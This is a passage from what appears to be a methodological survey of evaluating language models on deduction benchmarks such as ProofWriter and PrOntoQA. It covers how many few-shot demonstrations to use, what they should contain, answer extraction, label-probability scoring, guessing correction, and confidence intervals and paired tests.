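Demonstrations helped more consistently on ProverQA, the deduction benchmark with more natural English. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* compares zero-shot prompts with prompts containing eight demonstrations, and also tests altered demonstrations, which the next section covers. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports these results on the easy questions, with the mean and standard deviation over five runs:

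| Model | Zero-shot | Eight demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 79.7% ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 87.7% ± 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.0% | 96.1% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0% | 94.4% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.5% | 98.0% ± 0.5 |

The gains shrink as the models get better, partly because strong models have few errors left to correct. Demonstrations removed about 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and about 43% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The totals don't show how much of the improvement came from format.

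Scoring can be designed so that answer format doesn't affect measured accuracy. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) did this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* with graph tracking, a different task from deduction. The model reads a list of fruit names produced by a random walk on a hidden grid, then has to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The scoring program takes the candidate fruit to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of reading a written answer.

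Three Qwen3 models did better with demonstrations than without on all five grid shapes, and the gains levelled off between 1 and 32 demonstrations. Each demonstration placed the fruits differently, so the models couldn't just copy an answer. Matsutani and colleagues could recover the grid from the models' internal activity equally well regardless of the number of demonstrations, but erasing that information hurt performance more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have helped the models use a grid they had already worked out. Something similar could happen in deduction, but this experiment doesn't test it.

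The best number of demonstrations also varies in tests of whether one text follows from another. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Mistral did best with 3 demonstrations on one dataset, 10 on another and 2 on a third. Across the models, 10 or 15 was most often best. Some of this variation may be chance, since which of several similar scores is highest can easily change.

None of these sweeps uses ProofWriter or PrOntoQA. The closest evidence is the earlier result from *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, in which three demonstrations, one for each label, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ProofWriter from 50.7% to 63.7% but barely changed it on PrOntoQA. This fits the idea that demonstrations help a small model handle the third label, which PrOntoQA doesn't have.

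### Demonstrations and reasoning models

The DeepSeek-R1 paper's warning against few-shot prompts holds on some tasks but not all. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about absurd versions of everyday situations, found that demonstrations lowered accuracy for nearly all models. The table compares its result for DeepSeek-R1 with results from two of the studies above. The o4-mini figures count unreadable outputs as failures.

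| Model | Task | Demonstrations | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | logic with arithmetic | 3 | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT5-mini | logic with arithmetic | 3 | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| o4-mini | proofs from SNOMED CT | 1 | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Absurd World* | several | 100% | 88% to 98% |

Both DeepSeek-R1 rows use the same May 2025 version of the model, so the difference must come from the task or the prompts. Demonstrations can also lower the accuracy of models without R1's long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the questions from Liu and colleagues fell from 86.4% to 77.8% with three demonstrations.

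The strongest evidence that demonstrations can lower accuracy comes from mathematics and science. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025, a US maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they retrieved similar solved problems to use as demonstrations, with long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to 8 points.

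Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the model copies from a demonstration that only looks similar to the test question. In one case, the demonstration used the digits 1 to 8 to make two numbers as close together as possible, and the test question used the same digits to make a multiple of 22. The model carried over two groups that each sum to 18, which ignores most of what divisibility by 22 requires.

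The second cause is that the model fails to adapt a demonstrated method. One demonstration listed every pair of neighbours in order to forbid certain pairs. The test question forbade three occupied chairs in a row, so the model should have listed every three chairs in a row. Instead, it forbade any two neighbouring chairs from both being occupied.

One partial remedy was to let the model reason with the demonstration in view, then remove the demonstration before the model wrote its answer. This did better than ordinary one-shot prompting but worse than using no demonstrations.

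Copying should do less harm on PrOntoQA than on AIME, where problems with similar wording may need completely different methods. Matched demonstrations on PrOntoQA all use modus ponens in the same way, so a model that copies the structure of a proof will usually be right, as long as it doesn't also copy the names.

Demonstrations may also cause harm by making the prompt longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average when other material came before a problem. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell by 9% to 15% for four models. The added material was not demonstrations, so this is only a possible explanation for the harm they cause.

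Even when demonstrations help, they help less if the model already reasons at length. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) asked models to rate how difficult texts are to read. One example per difficulty level improved the correlation between the models' ranking and the correct one by 0.080 when the models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning. Further examples did not improve the ranking, but they continued to increase the number of exactly correct ratings.

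Demonstrations can help older and weaker models with more than answer format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* corrected the scoring to find answers in any of the expected places, and demonstrations still clearly improved LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the small LLaMA3.2-1B on maths problems. Stronger models from the Qwen2.5 series gained almost nothing, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

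Zero-shot prompting is a sensible starting point for a current reasoning model on a logic benchmark, provided that the instructions define the labels and the answer format. On deduction tasks, demonstrations have had little effect or produced a small gain, so the evidence doesn't justify ruling them out.

### Models that received different numbers

Giving models different numbers of demonstrations can also distort comparisons between them. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested 23 small models on PrOntoQA-OOD to find the size at which reasoning appears. They gave most models eight demonstrations but the GPT-2 models only three, because eight proofs by contradiction would not fit in GPT-2's 1,024-token context window.

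One paper reports that models become able to do proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model just below that threshold, the largest GPT-2 model at about 1.5 billion, had three demonstrations, while the one just above it had eight. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and had different training data. Without the GPT-2 models, the results only place the threshold between 1.1 and 1.6 billion.

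Hsiao and Dutta could also have tested every model with three demonstrations. If the newer models still succeeded, the number of demonstrations would not explain the gap.

### Running a sweep

A researcher can find a suitable count by testing several, such as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, on questions set aside for this purpose. Choosing the best count or prompt wording on the test questions would inflate the final score. For open-world ProofWriter, 0, 3, 6 and 12 work better, because its three labels can then appear equally often.

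Each count needs several random draws of demonstrations, since one unusual example can cause a dip like Qwen3-8B's. It helps to put each draw in a fixed order and use its first one, two, four and so on demonstrations, so that each larger prompt contains the smaller ones. With 200 questions, five draws and five non-zero counts, the sweep takes 5,000 responses, plus 200 for zero-shot. The instructions, test questions and reasoning setting should stay the same, and the token limit should leave room for the longest responses.

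For each number of demonstrations, the researcher should record the share of readable responses, the accuracy among them and how often the model gives each label. If overall accuracy rises only because more responses are readable, a clearer format instruction may work as well as more demonstrations. If the model starts giving one label much more often, accuracy on each label will show whether the model has improved or just changed its default answer.

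The final report should include the whole curve and the spread between draws, even if the main result uses only one count. On PrOntoQA, the curve should include zero and eight demonstrations so that readers can compare the result with current and older work.

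## What the demonstrations should contain

Besides the number of demonstrations, a researcher has to choose which problems they solve, how much reasoning they include, which labels they have and what order they come in. On deduction tasks, matched demonstrations, which solve the same kind of problem as the test question, are sometimes unnecessary and occasionally worse than simpler ones.

### Leaving out the rule that the test needs

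In 2023, Saparov and colleagues compared matched and unmatched demonstrations on PrOntoQA-OOD, in which the model has to write out a proof using one or more of six rules. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5. Most experiments used eight demonstrations per prompt, with 100 trials per condition.

With matched demonstrations, most of the models used each rule reasonably well, and GPT-3.5 did best. FLAN-T5, the smallest model, could use only modus ponens and conjunction elimination.

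Saparov and colleagues drew every demonstration from the five rules that the test question did not test. The models could still use both conjunction rules and disjunction introduction, and to some extent modus ponens, but they could not do proof by cases. In one question, Max was a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and the model had to prove that he was a gorpus. A valid proof requires supposing each of the three in turn, but GPT-3.5 wrote "Max is a tumpus" as if it were a fact and continued from there.

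The models also failed at proof by contradiction without a demonstration, except for GPT-3.5, which could use modus tollens instead. For example, given that every wumpus is loud and Rex is not loud, it could conclude directly that Rex is not a wumpus. The checking program accepts this rule.

The successes are less impressive than they look because some of the "missing" rules were probably still in the prompt. In this dataset, a proof by contradiction also uses modus ponens, disjunction introduction and conjunction introduction. If eight demonstrations are drawn at random from five rules, the chance that at least one is a proof by contradiction is 1 − (4/5)⁸, or 83%. Only conjunction elimination, proof by cases and proof by contradiction were reliably absent when intended, and the models needed a demonstration for two of those three.

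### Simple demonstrations for larger proofs

The next experiment used test proofs that combined two to four different rules. The matched demonstrations combined rules in the same way, while the unmatched ones each showed a single rule that the test proof needed. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the two kinds of demonstration gave nearly the same proof accuracy. PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes did better with the single-rule demonstrations.

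With 100 trials per condition, though, a difference between two accuracies near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a moderate advantage for either kind of demonstration could have gone unnoticed. GPT-3.5 and PaLM also had trouble when the proof needed four rules. In one case, a premise was that everything that is a wumpus, a jompus and a tumpus is not a *lorpus*. Asked to prove that Polly is not a *lempus*, GPT-3.5 changed *lorpus* to *lempus* in the rule and finished in one step.

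To test longer proofs, Saparov and colleagues used four demonstrations of depth two and test questions of depths two to five. Accuracy fell as the proofs got longer, and they conclude in their abstract that models "have difficulty generalizing to longer proofs". But accuracy mostly fell even when the demonstrations matched the test questions, so the main cause seems to be that long proofs are hard regardless of the demonstrations.

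The tests also included wider proofs, in which a single step joins more facts. The models were fairly good at taking one item out of a list longer than those in the demonstrations, perhaps because long lists are common in ordinary text. Only GPT-3.5 could also build longer lists.

### Demonstrations without distractors

Saparov and colleagues also removed the distractors from the demonstrations but left them in the test questions. This made little difference for most rules and models. The exception was GPT-3.5, which got worse at modus ponens and proof by cases.

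For example, one question that GPT-3.5 failed had 16 premises, and the proof that Sally is dull needed three of them: Sally is a brimpus, every brimpus is a grimpus, and each grimpus is dull. GPT-3.5 copied out 11 premises, eight of them irrelevant, and then added that Sally is a grimpus and that Sally is dull. The conclusion was correct, but the checker rejected the proof because each step must come right after one of the premises it uses.

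The demonstrations had probably taught GPT-3.5 to copy the premises. Without distractors, more of the premises belong in the proof, so copying them produces something close to a correct answer. The premises in these demonstrations also came in proof order, while those in the test question came in random order. Either the missing distractors or the ordering could have caused the copying.

### Why prompting differs from training

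Models usually do best when trained on the kind of problem they will face. The BERT models described earlier did badly when the sampling method changed. Demonstrations, however, don't change the model's weights, and eight examples are too few to teach much logic from scratch. They more likely show the model which of its existing abilities to use. A short example of each rule may be enough for that, and a complicated one may make the rule harder to recognize. If the model doesn't already use a method, such as supposing each case in turn, the demonstrations need to include an example of it.

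This is only a partial explanation. Saparov and colleagues point out that two popular theories, which treat prompting as a form of Bayesian inference or hidden training, don't explain why unmatched demonstrations would sometimes work better.

The four models are old, and current models may not fail in the same way. Later studies with the same rules leave this uncertain. Hsiao and Dutta included the tested rule in their demonstrations, so their results don't show whether a model could have managed without it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests 24 models on finding the first error in proofs, including ones that use cases and contradiction. This requires a model to follow a supposition, which is easier than deciding to make one.

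Newer models can still benefit from demonstrations when they aren't allowed to reason in writing. Matsutani and colleagues repeated their grid task with three closed models and told them to reply with only the name of a fruit. GPT-6.1-Terra scored over 80% with 32 demonstrations. All three models did clearly worse in a control that shuffled the random walk in the test question, so the demonstrations did more than help them rule out unlikely answers.

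### Untidy premises with the same reasoning

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* tests a subtler mismatch, using the eight ProverQA demonstrations mentioned in the previous section. It alters none, two, four, six or all eight of them by adding irrelevant facts and shuffling the premises. For example, if the original includes "Alice is a famous musician", the altered version might add "Bob is a famous musician". The written reasoning and the label stay the same and are still correct, and the test questions don't change.

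Each cell in the table gives accuracy with no demonstrations, with eight intact ones and with eight altered ones:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% / 79.7% / 80.1% | 57.3% / 72.9% / 68.1% | 53.0% / 57.8% / 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.0% / 96.1% / 96.4% | 74.3% / 87.2% / 86.0% | 58.3% / 75.0% / 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0% / 94.4% / 95.5% | 83.0% / 88.3% / 85.5% | 56.5% / 74.5% / 67.6% |
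| Gemma-4-4B | 82.3% / 95.5% / 96.3% | 65.5% / 85.2% / 80.9% | 61.5% / 70.2% / 70.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.0% / 97.3% / 97.0% | 90.2% / 91.5% / 90.8% | 87.3% / 85.9% / 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.5% / 98.0% / 97.6% | 89.0% / 92.1% / 91.7% | 82.0% / 87.1% / 86.6% |

The alterations made no difference on the easy questions, where Llama-3.1-8B gained about nine points from demonstrations whether or not their premises were altered. The benefit must therefore come from something the alterations didn't change, such as the answer format, the set of labels or the style of reasoning.

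Altering every demonstration did lower accuracy on the harder questions, by an average of 2.0 points on medium questions and 2.7 on hard ones across the study's 12 models. Intact demonstrations had raised accuracy over zero-shot by 8.2 and 7.7 points, so the altered ones kept about three quarters of the gain on medium questions and two thirds on hard ones. The alterations turned a gain into a loss only for Llama-3.1-8B on hard questions. It scored 1.1 points lower than it did zero-shot, a difference well within the variation between runs.

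The paper's title therefore overstates the danger for logic problems, but it better fits the paper's experiment on film reviews. The model had to label each review positive or negative in one word, and the alterations reversed the meaning of the demonstrations ("I can't say … that this film is wonderful") and changed their labels to match. With all 32 demonstrations altered, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.9% to 66.0%.

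On reviews altered in the same way, most models did better with altered demonstrations. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.3% with intact demonstrations and 99.2% with altered ones. The study didn't run an equivalent test on ProverQA, so we don't know whether altered demonstrations would help with altered logic questions. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter questions contain many irrelevant premises, so it seems safer to include some in the demonstrations.

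The ProverQA experiment also can't show whether the reasoning in a demonstration has to be correct, because every altered demonstration kept its correct reasoning.

### Showing the model how to search

InstructGPT's main weakness on PrOntoQA was choosing a valid step that led away from the answer. It sometimes found its way back, so Saparov and He tried to teach it to do this more often. They wrote demonstrations that followed a depth-first search, which explores one path until it fails and then returns to the last choice. For the Fae question, such a demonstration might read:

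```
Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore.
Carnivores are mammals. Fae is a mammal.
All mammals are warm-blooded. Fae is warm-blooded.
(This does not answer the query, so go back to "carnivore".)
Every carnivore is not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous. True
```

On five-hop questions with invented concepts and premises in reverse order, InstructGPT's proof accuracy was 55% with these demonstrations and 54.5% with ordinary ones. The search experiment had only 100 questions, too few to rule out an improvement of up to about 10 points, but enough to rule out the large gain we would expect if a few examples could teach the model to search reliably.

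Demonstrating mistakes may also lower accuracy. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studied ten reasoning models on maths and science problems and found that failed attempts in their reasoning biased what they wrote next. Removing the failed attempts substantially improved accuracy. These were the models' own mistakes, but a failed attempt in a demonstration could have a similar effect.

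Researchers now tend to teach search through training. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 already backtrack in their written reasoning, often repeating themselves. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) focuses on deduction. It translates the steps of A\*, an algorithm that explores the most promising option first, into English and uses the search to derive rewards for training. However, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that training on examples of search can lock a model into a poor search method and make it wordy, and that reinforcement learning can help models discover better methods.

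For a current reasoning model, there is little reason to put failed searches in the prompt. A demonstration that goes straight to the answer is shorter and still shows the format.

### Order and label balance

Early studies of demonstration order reported large effects. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which reordering the demonstrations changed accuracy by about 15% in either direction. The average effect in newer work is smaller. *Order Matters* (2025) found that the standard deviation of scores was about 2.0 points when the same demonstrations were randomly reordered, and 2.3 points when the demonstrations changed. Scores varied somewhat less for larger models.

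These averages cover classification and text generation, and reasoning may behave differently. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same demonstrations. Adding demonstrations made order matter less on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks such as number theory. Researchers therefore can't count on adding demonstrations to reduce the effect of order.

The best position for intact demonstrations varies by model. One condition of the film review experiment used 28 altered demonstrations and four intact ones. Llama-2-7B scored 70.1% when the intact ones came last, next to the test question, and 58.1% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with them first, at 92.8%, than with them last, at 85.2%.

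The labels also matter, because a model may favor whichever label is most common in the demonstrations. *BiasICL* (2025) increased the share of positive labels in a fixed number of demonstrations, and the models' share of positive predictions on medical images rose almost in proportion. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studies the same bias in a text task, where Llama-3.1-8B answers Yes or No about whether another model's answer is right. It describes the bias as directional, not symmetric, so extra Yes demonstrations and extra No demonstrations may not be equally harmful.

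The bias is probably weaker when the model writes a proof first, since a completed proof largely determines the label. It could still affect which label the model gives when it can't find a proof.

Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem if the test set is unbalanced in the same way as the demonstrations. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) faced this with a task in which models judge whether a step of reasoning is correct, including steps from logical deduction problems. Between 66% and 95% of its examples were correct steps, and so were most of the test steps. The paper therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label. For open-world ProofWriter, this would be

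(accuracy on True + accuracy on False + accuracy on Unknown) / 3,

which gives any constant answer 33%, however common its label is.

### How long the reasoning should be

A five-hop PrOntoQA demonstration contains 11 sentences of reasoning, compared with five for a two-hop one. This length difference may affect how much the model writes, which matters because models often stop before finding a proof.

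The recent evidence on demonstration length comes from tasks other than logic benchmarks. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer reasoning in the demonstrations generally improved scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The test used base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Yandex gave no demonstrations for harder problems because it found that they could restrict how long a model reasoned.

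Demonstrations don't need to include the full reasoning. *ThinkLog* (2026), which has models write logging statements for software, shortened the reasoning in its demonstrations from an average of 328 tokens to at most 100 with little loss in performance. Performance clearly dropped at 50 tokens or fewer.

For deduction, one sentence per proof step is a sensible minimum, because leaving out steps would show the model that it can skip them too. If all the demonstrations are short, they may also suggest that every proof is short, so at least one should be as long as the longest test proof.

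### Four demonstrations for open-world ProofWriter

The demonstrations below apply these findings to a test with proofs of up to five hops. Their premises are shortened, but real demonstrations should come from ProofWriter's training split and have about as many premises as the test questions.

```
1. Premises: Kind people are not rough. Gary is kind.
   Fiona is rough. Big people are white.
   Statement: Gary is not rough.
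   Reasoning: Gary is kind, and kind people are not rough,
   so Gary is not rough.
   Label: True

2. Premises: If someone is nice and green then they are smart.
   Furry people are green. Furry people are quiet.
   Red people are furry. Erin is nice. Erin is red.
   Statement: Erin is smart.
   Reasoning: Erin is red, and red people are furry, so Erin is
   furry. Furry people are green, so Erin is green. Erin is nice
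   and green, so Erin is smart.
   Label: True

3. Premises: Round people are not green. Young people are cold.
   White people are round. Smart people are young.
   Cold people are white. Harry is smart. Dave is green.
   Statement: Harry is green.
   Reasoning: Harry is smart, and smart people are young, so Harry
   is young. Young people are cold, so Harry is cold. Cold people
   are white, so Harry is white. White people are round, so Harry
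   is round. Round people are not green, so Harry is not green.
   Label: False

4. Premises: If someone is big and not cold then they are quiet.
   Quiet people are kind. Cold people are white.
   Anne is big. Bob is cold.
   Statement: Anne is not quiet.
   Reasoning: Anne would be quiet if she were big and not cold.
   She is big, but nothing proves that she is not cold. Nothing
   proves that she is not quiet either.
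   Label: Unknown
```

The proof about Gary shows the format in its simplest form. It also labels a statement containing "not" as True, so that the model doesn't associate "not" with False. Fiona is a distractor.

Erin's proof uses a rule with two conditions, which ProofWriter often requires. The rule that furry people are quiet applies to her but doesn't help, and the reasoning omits it. The premises are in reverse order, so copying them from top to bottom would not produce the proof.

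Harry's proof has five hops because models tend to stop before finishing long proofs and answer Unknown. It also shows that under the open-world assumption, a statement is False only if its negation can be proved.

The demonstration about Anne shows that Unknown is the right answer when neither the statement nor its negation can be proved. Its reasoning checks both, so that the model doesn't answer Unknown just because it is unsure. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) also distinguishes these two reasons for answering Unknown. The label would be False under the closed-world assumption, so the demonstration also shows which convention applies.

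With four demonstrations and three labels, one label has to appear twice. Here True is repeated, because a second Unknown could lead models to choose Unknown even more often, and they already overuse it. With six demonstrations, each label could appear once with "not" in the statement and once without.

For the order, a researcher could rotate the set so that each demonstration comes last for a quarter of the test questions. To find out whether a demonstration is useful, they could also leave it out and compare accuracy on a set of practice questions:

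usefulness = accuracy with all four − accuracy with the other three

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* defines usefulness in essentially this way, and a correct demonstration can have a negative value. With 200 practice questions, however, a difference of two percentage points is only four questions, too few to justify replacing a demonstration.

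## Turning responses into an accuracy figure

Researchers score responses in two main ways. A program either searches the model's text for a label, or ignores the text and compares the probabilities the model gives each possible label. The two methods can give the same model very different scores. With either method, some correct answers may be guesses, and a difference between two scores may be due to chance.

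### Finding the label in the text

A program that searches for a label needs a rule, and a reasonable-looking rule can easily fail. Here is an invented response to the earlier question of whether Harry is green, which has the label False:

```
The statement would be True if Harry were green. Harry is round,
and round people are not green, so Harry is not green.
Label: False
It would be a mistake to answer Unknown here.
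```

A rule that takes the first label in the text returns True, and one that takes the last returns Unknown. Only a rule that extracts the word after "Label:" returns the model's answer.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared three rules for extracting answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Verma applied each rule to the same 1,319 saved responses from Qwen3-8B. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after the dataset's own answer marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign at the end, gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

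Logic tests have only two or three possible answers, but the words "true" and "false" can also appear in a proof. For True/False questions, *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) searches only the model's final answer, not its reasoning, first for an explicit "label:" and then for the last "true" or "false". This order is sensible, though the second step would still count "the statement is not true" as True.

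The label may also be missing because the response hit its length limit. Verma varied this limit on GSM8K and kept everything else fixed:

| Limit in tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

These responses came from the model with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer and scored 8.4%. A generous limit adds little computation. When Verma raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because the model usually stopped by itself.

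On ProofWriter or PrOntoQA, a tight limit on output length would lower accuracy most on questions with long proofs. Accuracy would then fall with proof depth even if the model could have finished every proof without the limit.

### Missing and double answers

Some responses contain no label under any rule, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. In an earlier example, a program found a label in 80% of responses and 90% of those labels were correct. With 100 three-label questions, that makes 72 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 20 missing ones. The score then depends on how the researcher treats the missing ones:

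| Treatment of missing answers | Accuracy | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| count them as wrong | 72% | *CAVEWOMAN* |
| leave them out | 90% | *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* |
| replace them with random labels | about 79% | *ABCD* |
| make the model choose a label | 72% to 92% | *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* |

Leaving out unreadable responses gives the highest score and probably the least accurate one, since models may lose the format mainly on questions they can't solve. Replacing them with random labels gives the model credit for answers it never gave. *ABCD* (2026) uses random labels on a multiple-choice test, and found that its main extraction rule worked on over 95% of responses from most models but only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) removes an unreadable answer, puts back the words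 "So the correct choice is" and lets the model continue only with a permitted label. A response that gives two answers, such as "both A and C", counts as wrong.

Counting missing answers as wrong is the simplest policy, but it can create false gains. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested how models respond to compressed language. Gemma-4-E4B appeared to improve with compression on a set of science and maths questions, but the share of its responses that were readable also rose, from 49% to 88%. The paper therefore reports such gains only when at least 95% of the uncompressed responses were readable. More than half of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition missed this threshold, so anyone who counts missing answers as wrong should also report the readable share.

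### Comparing label probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt ends with "Label:", a program can compare the probabilities of True, False and Unknown at that point and take the most probable label as the model's answer, without generating any text.

Some labels consist of several tokens. Suppose that True and False are one token each, but the model's vocabulary splits Unknown into "Un" and "known":

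| Label | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| False | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Unknown | 0.15 × 0.60 | 0.09 |

The model's answer is True. A program that checked only the first token would have chosen Unknown, because "Un" has the highest probability of the three, but "Un" could also be the start of "Unclear" or "Under". In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking:

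log P(label) = Σ log P(token i, given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens)

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* scores ProofWriter and PrOntoQA by comparing label probabilities. Its models were trained to predict the next step of a proof without writing any reasoning, so they don't naturally produce a readable chain-of-thought. Extracting labels from their text would have measured their writing style as well as their ability. Label probabilities rank the labels even when a model would have rambled or used the wrong notation, so no answer is ever missing.

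The method has two drawbacks. It measures direct answers unless the model writes its reasoning first, so the study's 57.1% on PrOntoQA isn't comparable with the chain-of-thought scores above 95% in earlier sections. It also works only if the label could plausibly come next. Verma gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers, but 21.1% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of a chat reply, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The same kind of comparison gave 75.8% with a plain prompt and five demonstrations, so the problem was combining the method with the chat format.

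The gap between written answers and letter probabilities in a chat reply was much smaller for two other models, at 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. As a precaution, the curriculum study started the untrained model's reply with an answer cue in the format that the model itself uses. Label probabilities make format matter less, but researchers still have to get the prompt right.

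### Correcting for guessing

An accuracy of 55% means more on a three-label test than on a two-label one. With a chance level of c, the earlier formula for accuracy with guessing becomes a = s + (1 − s)c, where s is the share of questions that the model solves. Solving for s gives the usual correction for guessing:

s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

After its full curriculum, Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.9% on open-world ProofWriter with balanced labels, and 57.1% on PrOntoQA:

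- ProofWriter: (0.549 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.32
- PrOntoQA: (0.571 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.14

The PrOntoQA score is slightly higher before the correction but less than half as high after it. The same model scored 67.9% on closed-world ProofWriter, or 0.36 after correction, so most of the 13-point lead over the open-world score comes from having one fewer label.

The correction assumes that a model guesses at random among all the labels when it can't solve a question, but real models often have a default answer. The hypothetical model described earlier, which solves half of the True/False questions, scores 67% if it answers Unknown to the rest and 50% if it guesses True or False. The correction turns these scores into 0.50 and 0.25, although in both cases the model has found a proof or a refutation for a third of all the questions. The corrected figure is useful for comparing tests with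 different numbers of labels, but it doesn't show how many questions the model solved.

### The margin of error

A score also depends on which questions were sampled. The textbook 95% interval for an accuracy p on n questions is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula works poorly on small samples and when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers every question correctly, for example, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

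Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Saparov and He had already used for PrOntoQA. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs between

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For a perfect score, the lower end of Wilson's interval simplifies to n/(n + z²), so the models that scored 100% on 200 PrOntoQA questions with a solver could have a true accuracy as low as 98.1%. The choice of formula matters less on larger samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with about 88% correct out of 300, where the interval is 84.3% to 91.7% with the textbook formula and 83.8% to 91.2% with Wilson's.

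With 55 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 45% to 64%. That is too wide to interpret an experiment that Saparov and He ran on self-consistency, a method that samples several responses to a question and keeps the answer they agree on most. They sampled 40 responses per question from InstructGPT and grouped the ones that expressed the same proof. They weighted each response by its average token probability and chose the proof with the highest total. On 100 five-hop questions, 56% of the chosen proofs were correct, compared with 54.5% for ordinary prompting. (These are proof accuracies, which the next section covers.)

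A score of 54.5% is impossible on 100 questions, so the second figure must come from a larger run, presumably the main one with 400 questions. Even then, the difference between the two figures would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Saparov and He correctly report no significant difference, but self-consistency could still have helped or hurt moderately. A researcher would need about 390 questions per method to have a four in five chance of detecting a 10-point difference at this level of accuracy.

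Saparov and He's better evidence comes from individual questions. When asked whether Polly is angry, InstructGPT assigned an average probability of 97.8% per token to one wrong proof and 95.4% to the correct one. Sampling more responses is unlikely to help when a model is more confident in a wrong proof than in the correct one.

### Comparing two scores on the same questions

Two prompts or two models should answer the same questions, because some questions are harder than others and pairing removes that source of noise. The standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. It ignores questions that both got right or both got wrong, and counts only the disagreements:

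- b is the number of questions that only the first got right
- c is the number that only the second got right

If the two are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin flip. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish, calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as b to c. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation, (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), to compare pairs of scoring methods as well as pairs of models.

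Suppose that one prompt scores 84% and another 80% on the same 500 questions. The difference is 20 questions, but it could arise in different ways:

| Only the first prompt right | Only the second prompt right | Approximate p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.16 |

Both rows have the same accuracies, but only the first is good evidence that one prompt is better. Readers can't tell which row applies unless the paper reports the disagreements.

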